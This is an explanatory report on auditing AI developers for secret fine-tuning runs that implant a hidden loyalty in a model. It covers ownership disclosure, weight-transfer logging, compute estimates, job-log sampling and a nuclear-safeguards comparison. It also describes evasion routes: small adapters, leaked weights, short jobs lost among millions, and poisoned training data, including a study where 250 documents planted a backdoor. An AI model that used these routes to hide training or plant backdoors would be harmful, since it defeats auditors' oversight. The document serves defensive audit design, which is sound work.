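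New York's ownership rules are more useful for finding related parties. A large private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. A developer would therefore have to name a 27% shareholder while it was private, but might not have to after it went public.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, has similar ownership rules and requires outside audits from 2028. It doesn't specify which machines an auditor must examine, so the auditor and developer would have to settle that in their contract.

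### Listing all the machines

One strategy is to find every machine that could have trained the model and account for how its time was used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version that governments could use to check each other's compliance with a limit on large training runs. Inspectors first locate the AI chips, and each data centre then keeps a registry of what its chips did. Once inspectors have checked the registry, the data centre shows that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

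The main advantage for a process audit is that much of the evidence comes from outsiders, whose records the developer's leadership can't easily change. But the auditor can never be sure the list of companies, clusters and cloud accounts is complete.

Governments looking for very large runs might at first ignore sites with few chips. Scher and Thiergart warn against relying on this, because distributed training can spread one run across several sites, and sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might then need monitoring. An auditor looking for a short fine-tuning job can't safely ignore even small sites, because the job might fit on a small part of one.

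To find machines missing from the list, the auditor can search the developer's ledger for payments to companies that rent out chips. But the ledger won't show machines that a university provides for free or that an employee rents with their own credit card. Interviews may also help, and Scher and Thiergart expect both interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective.

Cloud providers could help more if they knew who was behind each account. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to carry out "know your customer" checks. The state's legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Even with such checks, a provider might refuse on privacy grounds to tell an auditor about an employee's personal account without a court order.

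### Guarding the weights

A secret fine-tuning job needs the model's weights, some chips, and a way to get the result into the product. A list of machines covers only the chips. The other strategy is to log every copy of the weights that leaves approved storage and check every checkpoint that enters the release path, the series of storage locations and approvals between training and the customer. The developer rejects any checkpoint without a record of the job that made it.

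The auditor can leave out any cluster that never received the weights, even one with 100,000 chips, because it can't have fine-tuned them. Contractors and employees' personal accounts that received no copy are also out of scope, so the auditor doesn't have to find those accounts.

The auditor still has to account for every chip inside the guarded area, because an undeclared job could run there without moving a copy of the model across the boundary. Inference fleets also hold copies, often with several cloud providers. The auditor can skip a full account of their computing only after confirming that nothing trained on those fleets can enter the release path or replace the model being served.

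If a copy of the weights leaked before logging began, the log of outgoing copies won't show it, and training could have taken place anywhere. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Training could also have taken place anywhere if the developer started from a model that was already public. In either case, the auditor has to rely on the check at the entrance to the release path.

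That check can miss an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves without changing its original weights. One table of weights might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A common kind of adapter stores its changes to that table as two narrow tables, each 4,096 by 16, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. An inspection limited to full-sized checkpoints would miss the adapter file, which the software that serves the model may load separately. The log therefore has to cover every file that can change the model's replies.

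Poisoned data can get past both strategies. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails, according to Banerjee and Aarne. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. An attacker can prepare such documents without touching the developer's weights or using its chips. The training then happens in a declared run on a declared cluster, so only examining the data could reveal the problem.

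The choice also depends on who is suspected. Guarding the weights works well against an engineer who can't alter the transfer logs, but a company's leaders could exempt a transfer from logging, so an auditor who suspects them also needs at least a partial list of machines. In practice, it makes sense to use the transfer logs to decide which machines need a full account of their computing, and to check those logs against statements from cloud providers.

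### A worked example

In the earlier example, reinforcement learning started from X, a checkpoint that no recorded job had produced. Suppose the developer owns two clusters and has one subsidiary, and the two companies have three cloud accounts between them, each with a different provider. The chip counts are invented.

| Place | Chips | Copies of the weights | What the auditor requests, and from whom |
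|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A, for training | 16,000 | Every checkpoint | Scheduler and storage logs from the administrators; meter readings from the electricity supplier |
| Cluster B, for serving customers | 8,000 | Released model | A record of every model file and adapter loaded or sent out, from the administrators |
| Cloud account 1, for serving customers | 6,000 | Released model | A usage statement and storage logs from provider 1 |
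| Cloud account 2, for research on small models | 4,000 | None, according to the transfer log | A usage statement and storage logs from provider 2, to test that claim |
| Cloud account 3, in the subsidiary's name | 500 | A copy of S, the declared fine-tuned checkpoint | Chip-hours for each day and storage logs from provider 3; a list of the account's users from the subsidiary |

The auditor also asks the finance department for records of all payments to companies that rent out chips, and the legal department for contracts with anyone outside the group who received weights. Executives declare their outside businesses. The auditor sends other large cloud providers a blank-form request about any accounts in the name of the developer or its subsidiary.

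If the auditor follows the weights, it has to account fully for the time of only the 16,500 chips in Cluster A and cloud account 3. For the 14,000 chips that serve customers, it has to check the files they load and send. For account 2, it needs only evidence that no copy of the weights arrived. If it relied on listing machines instead, it would have to account for the time of all 34,500 chips and keep looking for more.

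S was saved at 14:00 on 3 March, and X appeared at 02:00 on 5 March. The transfer log shows that a copy of S went to account 3 at 18:00 on 3 March. Provider 3 reports that the account used 64 chips for 20 hours on 4 March, or 1,280 GPU-hours, although the subsidiary had declared no training that day. The log of incoming files shows that X came from the same account. The auditor now knows which users to interview and which jobs to examine, but still has to find out what those chips computed.

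If the copy of S had leaked before logging began, the record of X's arrival would still have led the auditor to account 3. If neither transfer had been logged, the auditor would have had to notice 1,280 unexplained GPU-hours in the provider's statement. If the work had been done on an employee's personal account, with no record of either transfer, the auditor would have had only X itself as evidence.

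## How accurately can training compute be counted?

The 1,280 undeclared GPU-hours in the subsidiary's cloud account were easy to notice because the subsidiary had declared no training that day. On a busy cluster, an undeclared job may be hard to tell apart from declared runs, so the auditor has to estimate how many GPU-hours the declared runs should have needed. That depends on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they performed. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

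When good records exist, two estimates of the compute used in one large run can agree to within about 20%. That is usually accurate enough to tell whether a model has crossed a legal threshold, but 20% of a large run can be millions of GPU-hours.

### Two formulas

One formula uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains the 6. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula suits a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

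The other formula uses hardware records:

C = n × t × H × U

Here n is the number of chips, t is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. Chips often have to wait for data or for another calculation to finish, which lowers utilisation, and Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. If the number of chips changed during the run, the European Commission (2025) advises applying the formula to each period separately and adding the results.

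The two formulas are not fully independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations each token should require, so the hardware formula also depends on the model's size. Comparing the two results therefore can't reveal a false parameter count used in both. An auditor looking for undeclared work needs to know whether the recorded hours are too many or too few for the declared data at the declared speed, and the comparison can show this.

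### Both methods on one model

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to try both formulas. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report.

The hardware formula needs the total chip time. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with training figures for the whole model family, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405-billion-parameter version. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives its peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used to report utilisation. With 16,384 chips and texts of ordinary length, Meta reached 41% of this peak:

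(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.41 ≈ 4.50 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is 19% higher. Meta's utilisation ranged from 38% to 43% across stages of pretraining, so the gap could be from 10% to 25%.

| Way of counting | Estimate, in 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × N × D | 3.79 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 |
| NVIDIA's operations per text of 8,192 tokens, scaled up to all the data | 4.13 |
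| Hardware formula at 38% utilisation | 4.17 |
| Hardware formula at 41% utilisation | 4.50 |
| Hardware formula at 43% utilisation | 4.72 |

Part of the gap comes from attention, the calculation that relates each token to others in the same text. The simple formula leaves out attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Lost time may explain much of the rest. Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Taking 10% off the middle hardware estimate leaves 4.05 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the detailed count. The match could be a coincidence, because less than 10% of the time may have been lost, and the 30.84 million hours may include fine-tuning.

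Small misunderstandings can cause errors of a similar size. Meta's report describes the interruptions during a 54-day period of pretraining, but the listed hours imply that the whole run took about 78 days on 16,384 chips. Someone who mistook 54 days for the length of the whole run would get 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware formula, which is 18% below the simple estimate instead of 19% above it.

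Outsiders also have to guess at details that an auditor could read from the developer's training logs. Meta hadn't published how long one training step of its Llama model took, so *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints more efficiently, estimated 4.58 seconds from the number of chips, their speed and the batch size. The simple formula gives about 5.9 seconds for the same inputs.

The two methods often agree less closely than they did for Llama. Erben and colleagues compared them in 23 cases and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4. The researchers also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs had to be guessed.

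### Errors in the hardware estimate

A wrong guess at utilisation can cause a large error. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on newer NVIDIA chips and 18% once it includes the slow periods after restarts, so assuming 50% would overstate that run's compute by a factor of 2.8. Even carefully measured utilisation varies during a run. Meta's throughput on its Llama run varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the chips, and 1% of that run is about 308,000 GPU-hours.

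The auditor also has to know which peak speed the developer used to calculate utilization. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project that filtered dangerous material out of training data, each H100 chip averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second. This is 56% of the theoretical peak but 70% of the highest speed that one engineering guide considers achievable. An auditor who multiplied the theoretical peak by 70% would overstate the run's compute by 24%.

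The count also depends on the number format. An H100 has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so an auditor who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of two. If a run mixed formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest one. They accept that this may overestimate the compute, which is the cautious choice for a regulator checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is the wrong choice for an auditor looking for undeclared work, because an inflated estimate could make the declared runs seem to account for chip hours that were used for something else.

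Restarts use chip time without adding to the declared token count. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in those 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. After each crash, the run must repeat any work done since its last checkpoint. If a tenth of the 54 days was lost, the loss was about 2.1 million GPU-hours.

To save memory, training software may discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which adds arithmetic that the simple formula doesn't count. Repeating the whole pass through the model would add two operations per parameter, raising the formula's 6 to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports an 8 in the formula for Megatron-LM, a widely used training library, and recomputation may be the reason. A counter inside the chip would include these extra operations, but the usual measure of utilisation leaves them out. Meta avoided recomputation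 when it trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, so recomputation probably doesn't explain much of the gap in the Llama estimates.

Reserved chips may also sit idle or be used for other work. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, and Llama pretraining used at most 16,384 of them. The others could have supplied more than 10 million GPU-hours in 54 days. A bill for the whole cluster would give only an upper limit on the run's size. Two jobs can also share a chip, and according to Erben and colleagues, current tools can't measure how much each job used it.

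### Work that the simple formula misses

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many small networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N should include only the parameters that are active for one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so counting all the parameters would wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 above that threshold.

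For an adapter, the formula needs a different correction, because each frozen parameter of the original model requires about four operations per token instead of six.

Training compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning because generating the replies also takes compute. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. If training uses every reply once, the total compute is a third higher than the simple formula gives.

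If most replies are discarded, the error is much larger. Meta used a related technique called rejection sampling, in which the model wrote 10 to 30 replies to each prompt and a second model picked the best one for fine-tuning. If the replies are equally long and training uses each chosen reply once, the formula would cover only 9% to 23% of the compute used to write the replies and train on the chosen ones, even with the second model's compute left out.

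Sampling also makes chip-hours a poor guide to the number of operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a setup in which some chips generate replies while others train on them, and the training chips can work only as fast as replies arrive. Erben and colleagues say they have little insight into how companies train models to reason, although this training took a significant part of DeepSeek's compute.

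Synthetic data, which is text written by a model for use in training, raises the same problem on a larger scale. The tokens appear in D when a model trains on them, but they may have been generated months earlier, on other machines and for several models at once. The auditor needs a rule for deciding which model's total should include the compute used to generate them.

### What the European Commission counts

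The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give such a rule. An annex explains how developers should estimate training compute for the 10²⁵ threshold. They can use either formula or another method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format.

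| Counts towards a model's total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, including fine-tuning | Recomputation to save memory |
| Writing synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including text later discarded | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the models that went into a merged model | Training a parent model whose knowledge is passed on by distillation |
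| Training that produced weights used as a starting point | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Evaluations, safety tests and exploratory research |

Experts disagree about whether to count some kinds of compute. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because such data is easy to transfer between models and an auditor can't reliably tell which model wrote it. The Commission counts this compute unless the data is public, and says its list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

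An undeclared fine-tuning stage belongs in the total under these rules because it updates the parameters, but leaving it out would barely change the figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 30% margin is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the legal threshold itself. At Meta's utilisation, that equals nearly 8 million H100-hours. The margin is reasonable for deciding which models need more oversight, but a total this imprecise can't show that a developer has declared every stage.

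A developer can report a correct total for training compute that excludes thousands of experiments, all its evaluations and the training of its reward models. These activities use the same chips as the declared runs, so the auditor needs separate records of them before concluding that any chip-hours are missing.

### How small a declared stage can be

DeepSeek's report divides the chip time for DeepSeek-V3 into three stages. The chips were H800s, a variant of the H100, and the dollar figures are based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

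| Stage | GPU-hours | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% | $238,000 |
| Post-training (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% | $5,576,000 |

On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, all the declared post-training would have taken about two and a half hours. A 1% error in the pretraining figure would be more than five times the compute declared for post-training. An independent calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours for the model. That is about a tenth below the reported total, but the difference is almost 60 times the declared post-training compute.

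The table covers only what DeepSeek calls the official training. It leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and has no separate entry for the reasoning data that DeepSeek took from its R1 models for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues warn that figures like DeepSeek's can misrepresent the cost of development. When they trained Olmo 3, they ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and testing the checkpoints took a larger share of the compute than it had during pretraining.

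Later models may also use much more compute for reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers gave their 32-billion-parameter model an extra 21 days of it, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 12% of the GPU-hours used in pretraining. DeepSeek's 0.2% dates from December 2024 and shouldn't be taken as typical of 2026.

### How much of a company's compute goes to released models

Final training runs may account for only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

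These figures are rough. Epoch AI took the spending from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself, for models OpenAI released or published between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Its estimate for the final runs excludes preparatory runs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI lists the reported research spending for 2024 as $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute, and calls such numbers "quite uncertain". If the total was $4 billion, the final runs would account for 12.5% of it instead of 10%.

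OpenAI has since committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. This total covers more than research, so it can't be compared directly with the $5 billion. Epoch AI says that experiments also use more compute than final runs at other laboratories. No public compute estimate was found for the closed frontier models of 2026. The 10% share may have changed since 2024.

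At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $4.5 billion would rent 2.25 billion GPU-hours. Most of that time presumably went to ordinary research, and an auditor with full access would find records for much of it. Outsiders see only the released models, so they can't tell how the time not spent on those models was used.

### One run's error and a company's unexplained hours

The error in one run's total and the unexplained remainder in a company's chip-hours are different quantities. In the earlier example, Cluster A has 16,000 chips, which provide 11.52 million GPU-hours in 30 days. Suppose the auditor sorts this time by job, with the following invented results:

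| Use of Cluster A | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 6,000,000 | 52.1% |
| Documented experiments | 3,500,000 | 30.4% |
| Evaluation and synthetic data | 1,000,000 | 8.7% |
| Idle or under repair | 900,000 | 7.8% |
| Unexplained | 120,000 | 1.0% |

The auditor calculates the unexplained 120,000 hours by subtracting every documented use from the time available. Only tracing the missing jobs would reduce this remainder. Better knowledge of utilisation wouldn't, because the calculation doesn't use an estimate of FLOP.

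The compute formulas help the auditor check whether the declared runs really needed the 6 million hours in the top row. If utilisation is known only to within a tenth of its value, say 40% give or take four percentage points, the estimate is uncertain by about 600,000 hours, which is five times the unexplained remainder. Even if the auditor traced every missing job, undeclared work could still be hidden in the time recorded for a declared run.

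The acceptable uncertainty depends on what the auditor is looking for. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe is meant to rule out large forbidden runs. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, a run at the limit would need nearly 7 million H100-hours at 41% utilisation, far more than either the 120,000 or the 600,000 hours. But the 120,000 unexplained hours alone would be enough for more than 90 jobs like the one in the subsidiary's account.

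## Would the compute records show a fine-tuning run that implanted a loyalty?

A developer's total compute figures would almost certainly not reveal a fine-tuning run that implanted a loyalty, because the run could use less than a millionth of the compute used in pretraining. A complete list of jobs might reveal it, because the scheduler normally gives even a very short job its own entry. If someone implanted the loyalty by altering the data in a declared run, the records would contain no extra compute or job.

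### The size of the hidden run

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test case because Meta published so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and a speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip when 16,384 of them worked together. Suppose someone secretly fine-tuned this model on 10 million tokens. The simple formula for training compute gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.43 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

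At Meta's speed, this would take one chip about 17 hours (60,750 seconds), or all 16,384 chips together less than four seconds.

A 1% error in the pretraining total is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, over 15,000 times the compute of the hidden run. The 30% margin that the European Commission allows is about 470,000 times the hidden run. A smaller model would give similar ratios, because the number of parameters appears in both totals and cancels out. The hidden run's share depends only on the tokens, and here it is 10 million out of 15.6 trillion, or about one in 1.56 million.

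Ten million tokens is a guess at how much training a loyalty would need. Lamerton and Roger trained on 60,237 conversations for about 1.35 passes, but they don't report how long the conversations were. If they averaged 846 tokens, as Meta's fine-tuning conversations did, the training would total about 69 million tokens, or 116 GPU-hours on Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The true figure could be several times higher, because Lamerton and Roger's test conversations averaged almost ten replies from the model, and their training conversations may have been as long. Their largest model was about 13 times smaller than Meta's, and a bigger model might need more or fewer examples.

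A reinforcement-learning stage also needs compute to generate replies. Suppose the model writes 20 replies of 500 tokens to each of 10,000 prompts, or 100 million tokens in total, and is trained on every reply once. Generating the replies takes 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and training on them takes 2.43 × 10²⁰, which together would need 225 GPU-hours at Meta's pretraining speed. Chips usually work much less efficiently when they generate text, and if generation ran at a tenth of the pretraining speed, the total would be about 730 GPU-hours. These totals leave out the compute needed to read the prompts and rate the replies.

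| Hidden stage on a 405-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | 1% of pretraining compute is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning run | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17 | 15,600 |
| Lamerton and Roger's conversations, at Meta's average length | 69 million | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 116 | 2,300 |
| Reinforcement learning with sampling | 100 million | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 225 to 730 | 1,200 |
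| Large fine-tuning run | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 16,900 | 16 |

The last row is a very large amount of fine-tuning data, about 145 times the estimate for Lamerton and Roger's conversations, yet it would add only 0.06% to the pretraining total. In the running example, the subsidiary's cloud account used 1,280 GPU-hours on a day with no declared training, enough to fine-tune a model of this size on about 760 million tokens.

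Electricity readings wouldn't help much either, because the run would draw little power compared with the swings in a large data centre's power use. Fine-tuning all the weights requires enough memory for the weights and the optimiser's state, which take about 12 bytes per weight, or 4.9 terabytes in all. That means at least 61 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sixty-four chips would finish the small run in about 16 minutes and draw at most 45 kilowatts. Meta reports that power use across its data centre could change by tens of megawatts in an instant, for example when all the chips waited for a checkpoint to save.

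*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that governments could use to check compliance with agreed rules on large training runs. The paper says the system doesn't apply to small-scale training, and acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model could also cause serious harm. Inspectors would look for runs that occupy large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, but an undeclared fine-tuning stage can finish within hours.

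### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

Shavit cites the inspection of nuclear plants as a precedent for monitoring chips. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check which a country is making. The IAEA's inspectors also have to find small losses of nuclear material in large totals.

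At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, they draw up a balance for each accounting period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result would be zero if every measurement were exact and no plutonium had gone missing. In practice, scales and chemical analyses are slightly off and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, so the result is rarely zero. Inspectors therefore estimate its standard error, the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement errors alone would cause. They also need to know how large a loss matters. For this, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb from, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

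Suppose a hypothetical plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the standard error is 1% of that, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they investigate whenever more than 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kilograms, appears to be missing. They then have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss only if it is at least twice that large, about 263 kilograms, or roughly 33 significant quantities. To detect the loss of a single significant quantity with the same confidence, inspectors would need a standard error of 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of the plutonium handled.

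The same test applies to compute. Meta's pretraining run took 30.84 million GPU-hours. With a standard error of 1%, an auditor could reliably detect an excess of about a million GPU-hours. To detect the 17-hour run, the auditor would need a standard error of about 5 GPU-hours, or one part in six million. Even the run on 10 billion tokens would require a standard error of one part in 6,000.

Nuclear inspectors can improve their chances by drawing up balances more often and for smaller parts of a plant. An auditor can divide compute totals in the same way, which helps much more than measuring them slightly better. On 16,384 chips, one day's total is about 393,000 GPU-hours, and a 1% error is still more than 200 times the small hidden run. A single server with eight chips provides only 192 GPU-hours a day, so a 1% error is 1.9 GPU-hours. If the hidden run were spread over eight servers for 16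 minutes, it would use 2.1 GPU-hours on each, which is about as large as the error.

Accounting for compute differs from accounting for plutonium in several ways, most of which make the auditor's work harder. A chain reaction requires a minimum amount of plutonium, but nobody has found a minimum amount of compute for implanting a loyalty, so the auditor can't choose a "significant quantity" of GPU-hours and ignore anything smaller. Inspectors who doubt a measurement can often weigh the plutonium again, whereas an auditor who doubts a count of GPU-hours can only check the records. The compute accounts would also still balance if someone swapped the data in a declared run, while stolen plutonium would be missing from the plant's stock.

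Unlike plutonium powder, computing jobs come in numbered units, which helps the auditor. At an ordinary power reactor, where the plutonium stays inside sealed fuel assemblies, inspectors can count the assemblies and check their serial numbers. If an assembly is missing, the count is one short, however much plutonium the site holds. A complete scheduler log would let an auditor count jobs in the same way.

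### Finding one job among millions

The strongest counterargument to the figures above is that an auditor only has to find one row in a table of jobs, and a 17 GPU-hour job takes up one row just as the largest job does, however small its share of the 30.84 million GPU-hour total.

The table can be very long. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 chips between them. The clusters ran 4 million jobs, which used more than 150 million GPU-hours. The average job used about 37 GPU-hours, so a hidden run of 17 GPU-hours would be smaller than average. A run on 64 chips that lasted only 16 minutes might look slightly odd, but engineers also start large jobs that crash within minutes.

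Most rows in the job records account for very little of the compute. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), pretraining made up 0.9% of the jobs but 69.5% of the GPU time on one cluster, and 3.2% of the jobs but 94.0% of the GPU time on another. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used by a single language-model project, where jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3% of the total but took 73.3% of the time. An auditor who worked down from the largest job could explain most of the GPU-hours without looking at 95% of the rows, and a short fine-tuning job would be among those rows.

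Suppose exactly one job in the log is the hidden run. The chance that the auditor finds it is:

P = c × (n ÷ M) × d

Here c is the chance that the auditor's list includes the hidden job, M is the number of jobs on the list, and n is the number the auditor picks at random to examine. d is the chance that an auditor who examines the hidden job recognises it as undeclared. The table below shows n ÷ M for several ways of choosing jobs. The first three rows use Meta's figures, and the job counts in the last two are invented.

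| How the auditor chooses jobs | Jobs on the list | Jobs examined | Chance of examining the hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 11 months | 4,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.025% |
| From all 11 months, favouring jobs that used more GPU-hours | 4,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.011% |
| At random from a 36-hour window on the larger cluster | 10,800 | 1,000 | 9.3% |
| At random from jobs that read release-candidate weights | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
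| All jobs that read those weights and saved a model file | 150 | 150 | 100% |

The second row comes from a method that financial auditors often use, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection and so picks large payments more often. The method makes sense when the auditor is worried about large errors. For a small hidden job it does worse than picking rows at random, because each draw has only a 17 in 150 million chance of choosing that job.

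Randomly sampling the whole log is an impractical way to find a single job, because the auditor would have to examine 3.8 million jobs for a 95% chance of including it. The odds improve if the secret work took several jobs, which is likely, because the first attempt at a training run often fails and whoever runs it will probably want to test the result. If ten hidden jobs fell within the 36-hour window, a random sample of 1,000 jobs from that window would have about a 62% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of the same size from the full 11 months would have only a 0.25% chance.

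Targeting works better because a hidden run that implants a loyalty in the model customers will use must read that model's weights, or those of an earlier checkpoint in its lineage. The auditor can use the storage access log to find every job that read one of these files, and ignore the rest of the cluster's work. The list of jobs may still be long. Meta put Llama through six rounds of fine-tuning and preference training, and at each stage it averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. Each experiment and each test of a checkpoint would add at least one job to the list.

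The auditor can narrow the list further by checking which files each job saved. A test saves scores and replies, but a training job saves new weights. A full copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but the auditor also has to look for adapters, which are much smaller. Software can then match each remaining job to a declared run by its code, settings and input files, so people only have to examine the jobs that don't match one.

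The other two factors in the formula lower the 100% in the table. To take invented figures, if there is a 90% chance (c) that the storage log recorded the hidden job's read and an 80% chance that a reviewer recognises the job as undeclared, the overall chance falls to 72%. Storage access logs are often kept only briefly, so c could easily be much lower. If nobody logged the reads, the auditor has to go back to searching by date.

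A job's description is weak evidence of what it did. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* sorted jobs into types by the division that ran them and by details such as job names. This is reasonable for a study of how people use a cluster, but the person who submits a job usually chooses its name, so an auditor can't assume that a job named "evaluation" was one. The auditor also needs to check cancelled jobs. On the cluster described in *SAKURAONE*, they took up 73.5% of the GPU time, because teams often can't tell in advance how many steps a training run will need and cancel it once it has run long enough.

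Rows also don't match runs one to one, so an auditor who expects one row for each declared run will find too many. On Meta's research clusters, no job could last longer than seven days, so a run as long as Llama's 78 days of pretraining would need at least 12 jobs there. When a hardware fault stopped a job, the system restarted it under the same job number, so an auditor who counts only job numbers may miss some restarts.

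Even a complete list of jobs wouldn't reveal extra training inside a declared job. Seventeen extra GPU-hours in a run that used 100,000 would be 0.017% of the total, far below ordinary variation in speed. The auditor would have to examine the job's code, settings and intermediate checkpoints to find the extra training.

If a scheduler administrator is under suspicion, the auditor should compare the scheduler's rows with other records of when the chips were busy. However, a deleted job that used 64 chips for 16 minutes may be too short to show up in an hourly summary.

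### Poisoned data in a declared run

Banerjee and Aarne think attackers are most likely to compromise a model by poisoning its pretraining or post-training data. If poisoned text replaces the same amount of ordinary text in a declared run, the compute estimate from the formula 6ND does not change. The job also runs on the same chips for the same time, so the replacement does not show up in the compute totals or the job list.

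An attacker may need very little text to implant some kinds of behaviour. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times, making 72 models.

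The documents were meant to install a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by how unpredictable the text became after the trigger. They found that 100 documents failed to install the backdoor, but 250 installed it in models of every size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

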